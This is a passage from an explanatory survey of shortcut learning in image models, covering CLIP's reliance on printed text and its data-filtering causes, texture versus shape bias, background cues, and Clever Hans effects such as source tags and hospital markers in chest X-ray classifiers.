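The removal test concerns a finished model. To test whether repeated text causes a model to learn to read, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on selected parts of LAION-2B. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on three million pairs each time:

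| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text | 7.1% |
| Images with text, no caption word repeated | 19.3% |
| Images with text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% |
| Images with text, all caption words repeated | 1.2% |

These models are weak because three million pairs is very little data for CLIP, but the pattern in the first three rows also holds with twelve million pairs (36.0, 40.9 and 12.9 percent). The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that text in the picture does little damage if the caption doesn't repeat it. Every picture in that subset contained text, yet the model did almost as well as one trained on a random selection.

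Lin and colleagues tested how well models read by rendering single words on plain backgrounds and scoring each image against the same word as a caption. Models trained only on images with text read best, and those trained only on images without text read worst. In the corresponding experiment on CC12M, the ResNet's average score was 0.220 when trained on images with text, 0.186 on a random selection, and 0.121 on images without text. Raising the share of repeated words further did not improve reading on this test, possibly because captions made up entirely of repeated words tend to be short.

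The poor recognition in the last rows has two possible causes. The models may have relied on the words rather than the objects, or the pictures may have contained few objects to learn from, as posters and book covers do. Maini and colleagues separated these causes in an experiment. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added further pairs of one type at a time, and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added. Photographs with their own captions written across them improved accuracy about as much as unaltered photographs (+0.27 and +0.23). Captions written across unrelated pictures reduced it about as much as wrong labels (−0.89 and −0.80). For ordinary recognition, then, the main problem is the missing object. But accuracy on ordinary images doesn't measure how a model responds when the writing and the object conflict. A model could learn objects well from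 photographs with captions written on them while also learning to rely on the writing.

Lin and colleagues repeated the training with BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about images. Training on images that contained text, rather than on text-free images, raised its accuracy from 13.7 to 19.1 percent on questions that require reading, but lowered it from 71.2 to 68.9 percent on questions about ordinary photographs.

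### CLIP scores choose the next model's data

LAION's captions come from alt-text, the descriptions that web pages supply in case an image cannot load. Much of it has little to do with the picture, so LAION's developers used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes dropping all pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest when they built the larger collection that includes LAION-2B (*LAION-5B*, 2022). This filter alone removed about 90 percent of 50 billion candidate pairs. The team then trained new CLIP models on the pairs that remained.

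If CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat words printed in the image, the filter will admit more of them, and the next model will be more likely to learn to read text in images. DataComp, a later project for comparing ways of selecting training data, used a similar filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that this filter kept the 30 percent of DataComp's raw pool with the highest CLIP scores.

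The filter became popular because it works. In a comparison by Maini and colleagues, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6 to 27.3 percent on a DataComp pool of 128 million raw pairs. But high-scoring pairs are not always good training data. Lin and colleagues removed the text from LAION images and grouped the pairs by how much their scores changed. The group whose scores fell most had a higher mean score than the group whose scores rose (0.376 against 0.319), but a ResNet trained on it reached an ImageNet accuracy of 0.9 percent, against 18.1 percent for one trained on the other group.

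*SCAM* provides the best evidence that the filter passes on the weakness to typographic attacks. It compares models with the same architecture, trained by the same team on differently filtered versions of the DataComp pool. The model trained on the unfiltered pool chose the object over the handwritten word in 88.7 percent of attacked photographs, while the model trained on the CLIP-filtered pool did so in 71.2 percent. Both models were right about 98 percent of the time when the words were covered. Models trained on data filtered for captions or images related to ImageNet's classes scored 91.8 and 91.0 percent on the attacked photographs, so filtering alone does not explain the drop.

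A larger model trained on a larger pool shows nearly the same drop, from 74.7 to 57.6 percent. However, a filter modelled on LAION's lowered the score by 9 points in the smaller comparison and not at all in the larger one, so the drop depends on how the filter is set up. The problem also predates the loop. OpenAI's CLIP scored far lower than any of these models, at 39.7 percent for the smaller architecture, even though OpenAI had gathered its data by search query. The filter seems to amplify a tendency that captioned web images already produce.

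The same bias affects CLIP scores when researchers use them to grade images. *TikZero* (2025), a study of programs that draw figures from captions, found that a drawing could score well because it contained words copied from its caption. When the researchers blanked out the text in the drawings, models that worked directly from the caption's words kept 34 to 51 percent of their original scores, while most versions of TikZero kept 61 to 78 percent.

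### Training with less text

The simplest remedy, discarding every image with text in it, also loses useful pictures such as labelled wine bottles. T-MARS, proposed by Maini and colleagues, instead filters pairs by how well the caption matches the rest of the picture. It finds the text, paints over it, scores the result with CLIP and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. Training then uses the original images, text included. With 64 million LAION pairs, this raised a ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for a filter that dropped every image whose text overlapped with its caption. In the 500 pairs sorted by hand, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 that matched only through text, but also 50 of the 96 that matched through both text and visual content.

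T-MARS aims at better recognition, and the pairs it tries to keep include those in which an object appears with its name. A direct test against typographic attacks came from Apple. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, trained CLIP models for the same number of steps on four versions of a collection of 1.1 billion pairs, about 40 percent of which had text in the image. They then tested the models on ImageNet photographs, first unaltered and then with the name of an easily confused class printed on each:

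| Training data | Unaltered | With a wrong class name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The model trained on images without text lost only 2 points under attack, whereas the standard model lost 33. The random selection shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause this difference. With a larger network, accuracy under attack rose from 41.5 to 74.6 percent. Blurring helped much less, perhaps because text detectors miss some words. Discarding a whole picture also discards the words that the detector missed in it, while blurring leaves them readable.

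Changing the training data almost eliminated the error, which strongly supports the default claim that ordinary training produces it. The result does not refute the necessity claim, because a model that has hardly seen text may never have learned to connect the word "pizza" with the food, and would then have no shared concept that could cause the error. Cao and colleagues accept that their model may be unable to read and recommend using a separate program to read text. They also removed all images with text, whether or not the captions repeated it, so their test does not isolate the effect of repetition.

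A less drastic option is to rewrite the captions so that they describe the scene. Whether this weakens the attacks presumably depends on whether the new captions still repeat the printed words. *SCAM* includes two equally large versions of MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The version trained with rewritten captions was right on 66.6 percent of attacked photographs, compared with 62.3 percent for the other. A difference of 4 points between two models is weak evidence that rewriting helps, and it is far smaller than the effect of removing the text. Rewriting can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that machine-written captions for videos improved retrieval but made classification less accurate, and it attributes the lower accuracy to repetitive phrasing.

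CLIP-filtered data is still in use despite the experiments of 2023. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most reproductions of CLIP outside OpenAI still rely on open web collections, most commonly LAION's. Liu et al. (2026) note in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that recent work on typographic attacks has instead moved towards changing models after training. These methods leave the training data unchanged and try to locate the parts of the network that respond to text in images.

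## Texture against shape in image classifiers

Networks trained without captions can also follow misleading cues. A standard ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71 percent for a photograph of a cat. When researchers replaced the cat's fur with the texture of elephant skin, the network's top prediction was "Indian elephant" at 64 percent, and none of its top three predictions was a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images and tested people and four convolutional networks on them.

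Many researchers believed at the time that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos had reason to doubt this. He explains in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that networks were known to cope badly with noise, which quickly distorts an image's fine structure but leaves an object's shape largely intact.

### How the conflict images were made

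The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For elephants, these showed patches of skin. Bottles have no typical surface pattern, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

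They then used style transfer to combine photographs with textures. This method adjusts an image until its layout resembles the photograph's and its visual features occur together in combinations similar to those in the texture picture, regardless of position. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

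Simpler tests had been inconclusive. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but networks often fail on pictures that don't look like their training photographs, whichever cue is missing. Style transfer keeps the images closer to natural photographs.

Ten people took the conflict test. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the share of shape decisions is

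$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

| | Shape share |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same images. It classified 11.7 percent of them by shape and 48.4 percent by texture, so about 40 percent of its answers matched neither cue.

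### Training on stylized images

If networks use texture because it suffices for ImageNet, they should stop when texture no longer predicts the class. Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but replaced the textures. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81 percent of its shape-or-texture decisions, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original photographs. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network had not just learned to ignore the effects of one method.

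Networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels were also trained, to check that texture was no longer enough to classify the stylized images. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among such a network's top five predictions 70.0 percent of the time. On the stylized version, the figure was 10.0 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for a full ResNet-50.

Training only on stylized images lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Training on both kinds of images and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7 percent, but the shape share of 81 percent is for the network trained only on stylized images.

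That network was more accurate than the ordinary network on noisy images but less accurate on blurred ones, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges. On a standard set of 15 corruptions, the two networks had about the same average error (77.3 against 76.7 for the ordinary network). The network trained on both kinds of images had a lower average error, 69.3.

### Cropping, distortion and the training objective

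Training on stylized images shows that a convolutional network can classify by shape, but doesn't explain why it normally relies on texture. Hermann and colleagues first checked whether shape is harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. They also used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that the large and small letters could be identified equally well. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to do so.

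They found a larger cause in data augmentation, the practice of altering training pictures at random. A common form cuts out a piece of each picture, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog photograph may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise had a similar effect, and the gains added up:

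| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape share | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
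| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network mostly chose shape without having seen a single stylized picture, although it lost more than 5 points of ImageNet accuracy.

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated reached 32.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for one trained on class labels. SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, reached 37.0 percent. But a network trained on class labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4 percent, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage. Architecture also had a modest effect, and replacing convolution with attention hardly changed the result (20.2 against 23.2 percent).

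Even the networks that favoured texture still encoded information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a trained ResNet-50 and fitted simple classifiers to the output of its last convolutional layers. These classifiers identified the texture of a conflict image 80.9 percent of the time and its shape 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to identify than texture.

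### Removing one cue at a time

Whether the networks really preferred texture is disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the conflict-image experiments. First, the textures also contain colour and small shapes, as in the pictures of many bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the object does. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

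The second objection, that the texture is more available than the shape, has experimental support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks scored higher on shape when the texture was confined to the object, even though the object's shape was the same. The increase was about as large as the one from stylized training. Geirhos and colleagues had already found a weaker texture preference when they cut textures out in the shape of an object and left the background white. The icons, however, could only have affected the human scores.

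Burgert and colleagues removed cues from ordinary photographs instead. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

- cutting it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, to remove the overall shape;
- doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid, to remove smaller shapes as well;
- smoothing the surfaces while keeping the edges, to reduce texture;
- converting it to greyscale.

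Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the pictures. This time people chose from a list of names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP, image transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
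| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, and that the conflict test had made this look like a texture bias.

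The comparison between rows is less reliable. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 27.6 and 79.5 percent. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the pieces that ordinary photographs don't have. Comparisons within a row avoid the problem of unequal removal, and they show that the basic ResNet-50 depended on each of these cues more than people did, and most of all on small-scale structure.

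A conflict test shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, while a suppression test shows how much the model's accuracy depends on a cue. A model may follow a cue it doesn't need. The CLIP models in *SCAM* followed misleading words, but they recognised nearly every object once those words were hidden. A suppression test that removed text from ordinary photographs of objects would probably have shown almost no reliance on it, and only a conflict test exposes the weakness to typographic attacks.

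### What the shape share leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself, because a model that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has the same shape share as one that names them in 80 and 20 percent. The share can therefore rise because a network gets worse at naming the texture. This happened in one of Hermann and colleagues' experiments, where a filter that emphasises edges raised the share from 19.5 to 24.8 percent. The network named the texture much less often (down from 48.4 to 38.9 percent) and the shape only slightly more often (up from 11.7 to 12.8 percent). The larger gains in the table above are more convincing, because there the network also named the shape more than three times as often.

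Claims of reduced texture bias also need careful statistics. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of published methods and found that some had no significant effect.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from 20 classes, half of them easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. They isolated each cue, let the model choose among all its classes, and scored it by how high it ranked the right one. On this scale, where 0.5 means no preference, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. This suggests that the network can use each cue about equally well on its own, but the new test doesn't measure which cue it would favour when the two conflict.

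### Newer models and prompts

Models trained on much larger datasets rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a shape preference in open versions of CLIP and also in DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of small image encoders shifted them from texture to shape, but the DINOv2 result suggests that language isn't necessary for a shape preference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images also favour shape more than traditional convolutional networks do, though the preference varies a lot between kinds of objects.

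Vision-language models, which take images and answer questions about them in text, rely on shape more than the older networks do but less than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave models from 2023 and 2024 the original conflict images and asked which of 16 categories fitted best. The models' shape shares ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. Many of them use the same CLIP encoder, which had a shape share of about 60 percent on its own.

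A prompt can shift the preference to some extent. Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model write prompts repeatedly, giving it the scores of its earlier attempts. The prompts moved the shape share of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 percent with little change in accuracy. They were selected on the test images, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. Prompts moved models towards texture more easily than towards shape, partly because neutral prompts already gave results close to those of shape prompts. People have a similar limit. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other participants to ignore the shapes, the participants still chose shape about 70 percent of the time.

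The prompt can have this effect only if the encoder's output contains both cues. But Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models gave nearly all their confidence to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7 percent of the images. The researchers infer that the language model discards one of the cues, though training a model to answer with a single letter might also make it overconfident.

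Somewhat later models still have trouble when they get nothing but an outline. *BareBones* (2026) includes a test in which models name a creature from a full-colour picture or from its silhouette:

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 8.5% |

*BareBones* attributes the drops to dependence on texture. But a silhouette also lacks colour and the contours inside the outline, so the test can't isolate the effect of texture. It is also a suppression test, so it doesn't measure which cue a model follows when texture and shape conflict. A model that needs texture to name a creature might still go by shape in that case.

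### Elephant skin and handwritten notes

The cat with elephant skin and the apple with an "iPod" note are both cue conflicts. In both cases, the network retains information about the cue it doesn't follow, and different training data can change which cue it follows.

However, an elephant's skin is part of the animal, so a classifier that ignored texture would give up real evidence about the object. For some tasks, texture is the intended cue. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied heavily on texture, probably because fields and residential areas are largely defined by their patterns. A note on an apple is more like the grass behind a cow, because someone can remove it without changing the object.

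No real animal corresponds to the cat with elephant skin, and the people in the experiment were told that neither answer was wrong, so the network's answer is a mistake only if the human preference for shape is the standard. The labelled apple, by contrast, is an apple, so classifying it as whatever the label says is an error.

The difference also limits the remedies. Cao and colleagues removed pictures containing text from CLIP's training data, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose. Texture cannot be filtered out this way, because every photographed object has a surface. Geirhos and colleagues instead made the surfaces uninformative, which lowered their network's accuracy by 16 points.

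Their result also bears on the inheritance claim. After stylized training, the network had the same classes and still combined all its evidence into one score for each, but shape now usually outweighed texture. So combining cues in one score doesn't determine which cue dominates. The network's new difficulty with blurred images suggests that it had replaced some errors from relying on texture with errors from relying on sharp outlines, as the default claim would predict. The experiment is weaker evidence about the necessity claim, because class scores are only the last step in a network, and it did not establish whether shape and texture share a representation in earlier steps.

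## Backgrounds, watermarks and hospital markers

A classifier that relies on the background can fail on an ordinary photograph of an animal outside its usual surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned "cow" with 99 percent confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

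### Animals at new camera sites

Beery and colleagues studied the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Their dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network to identify animals in pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and at nine new ones.

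| Error rate | Familiar sites | New sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, more than halved the errors at both the training sites and new sites, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice as high as at the training sites. The network therefore relied on something specific to its training sites. We can't tell from this experiment how much of that was the background, because a rectangular crop leaves some background in the picture and new sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

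Using all the training pictures from the same ten sites instead of half of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 83.0 to 83.4 percent.

### Recombining objects and backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into other scenes. They grouped the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so that guessing would be right 11 percent of the time. The new background came from the same class, from a random class or from the next class in a fixed order. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training pictures:

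| Test picture | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on four times as many | Trained on objects with random backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
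| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Background without the object | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

Pasting leaves rough edges and can lower accuracy even when the background matches. The fairest comparison is therefore between the second and third rows, which both contain pasted objects. The first network lost 20 points when the background no longer matched the object, and the second lost 14.

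The third network lost no accuracy, because backgrounds had been uninformative throughout its training. But on unaltered pictures it was 13 points less accurate than the first network. Some of this gap is probably because it did not use helpful evidence from backgrounds, as with stylized training, and some may be because it was never trained on unpasted pictures.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the first network's answers picture by picture. For about 35 percent of the pictures, it was right about the original but wrong once the object had a random background. The original background misled it about an object it could otherwise recognise in only 3 percent of the pictures. Pasting probably caused some of the errors in the first figure, but the difference is large enough to explain why training rewards attention to the background.

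A deliberately chosen background does much more harm. For 87.5 percent of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network assign the object to the background's class. This is a worst case, since they could try many backgrounds for each object.

Networks trained on the full ImageNet depended less on the background. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points between the second and third kinds of test picture, compared with 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more data explained the difference, but neither accounted for much of it. The more accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone and also less easily misled by them, so a network can get better at using backgrounds without depending on them more.

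### CLIP and backgrounds

CLIP uses backgrounds too. Waterbirds, a common test, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water, and the model has to tell water birds from land birds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water birds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land birds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

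Wang and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to look for the same weakness in unedited photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset covers 45 kinds of animals photographed by users of the iNaturalist app. One part shows animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass.

Real photographs avoid pasted edges but give researchers less control. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that CounterAnimal's two parts were based on CLIP's own accuracy, so a drop in accuracy between them needn't be due to the background. If researchers put the pictures that CLIP tends to get wrong into one part, CLIP will do worse on that part even if the cause is something else, such as smaller or partly hidden animals. *Concept Regions Matter* instead tests 18 versions of CLIP on controlled variants of pictures. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026)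 includes a control that CounterAnimal lacks, placing the same cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and noise to measure how well a model recognises them without any scene.

Text in images is probably a bigger problem for CLIP than backgrounds are. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP resists misleading visual associations better than linear classifiers do, but is significantly worse at handling text in images.

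### The tag on the horse photographs

Some misleading cues aren't part of the scene. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were highly accurate on classes such as "horse" and "car" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs.

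To find out what the classifiers used, the researchers divided each score among the pixels of the picture. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output and gives pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ such that

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for the class. A heat map of these shares highlights the pixels that contributed most. For the neural network, these were the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they were in the lower left corner, where some of the photographs had a tag naming their source.

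About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it hardly ever appeared in other classes. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tag was a rare but very reliable cue, and it also helped on the test photographs because they came from the same source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, and neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

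Researchers often call such cases Clever Hans effects. The name comes from a horse that appeared to understand questions but was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through individual heat maps, and discovered it only when they grouped the heat maps by similarity across the whole dataset. The two classifiers had learned different shortcuts from the same photographs, and checking for the first would not have revealed the second.

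### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiology reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong cue to the diagnosis.

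They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana.

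The combined score was higher than either separate score because the network could also rank Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. A rule that ignores the lungs can do the same. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of the other X-rays that do. If the rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and treats X-rays from the same hospital as ties, which count half, then

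$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

In the full dataset, $a$ is about 0.91 and $b$ is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

They then tested whether the network exploited this difference. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below applies the formula to these groups, and the last two give the AUC of the trained networks:

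| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The hospitals were presumably about as easy to recognise in every group, so the experiment changed the cue's predictivity but barely changed its availability. As the hospital became more predictive, the network did better on X-rays from the two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. It is less certain whether performance on the Indiana X-rays got worse, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia.

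A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

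Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images.

Similar problems appeared in later work on COVID-19. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove the known differences between data sources, partly by cropping the X-rays to the lungs, but the networks still learned cues specific to the source.

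### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on ImageNet associate a watermark with the class "carton", a shortcut similar to the horse tag. They also found that making a model rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another, which they compared to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

A likely reason is that training still favours whatever predicts the class. Suppose that both the background and a watermark indicate "carton". If researchers randomise the backgrounds, the watermark remains as predictive as before, and the background no longer competes with it. The network could equally come to rely on the object itself, which also remains. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that no theory yet explains when the effect occurs, and that in practice researchers can edit only some of the shortcuts in their data. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes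 a method against several shortcuts at once, also leaves open how they interact, but suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a strong one.

Researchers who repair a model against typographic attacks should also test it against other misleading cues. Cao and colleagues trained CLIP on pictures without text, which might have increased its reliance on backgrounds. Their accuracy figures for ordinary photographs would not show this, since backgrounds usually help the model classify those photographs correctly.

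### Models trained without class labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such effects in image encoders trained without class labels. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and a similar method, Barlow Twins. They first examined which parts of two pictures made an encoder treat them as similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied partly on a written logo in the corner of both, while the other two relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three focused on the people in the pictures.

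The researchers then trained simple classifiers on each encoder's output, one for eight kinds of truck and one for 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers with a logo added to every picture, and the fish classifiers on pictures with people in them, balanced so that the presence of a person no longer helped:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
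| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy because of the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more than CLIP on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to what each training method rewards. Reading text helps CLIP match images to captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to match crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops.

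They conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. That seems too strong for CLIP, since Cao and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors that printed words caused in it by changing only the training pictures. CLIP also learned from different data than the other two encoders, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. More likely, the method rewards reading words in images, and the data determine how much that reading helps.

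The same weakness appeared in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 with 88.6 percent accuracy. It was right about every NIH X-ray in the test, all of which were negative, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative X-rays from the other source. PubMedCLIP had treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they had written annotations on them. (Typographic attacks can also mislead medical versions of CLIP.)

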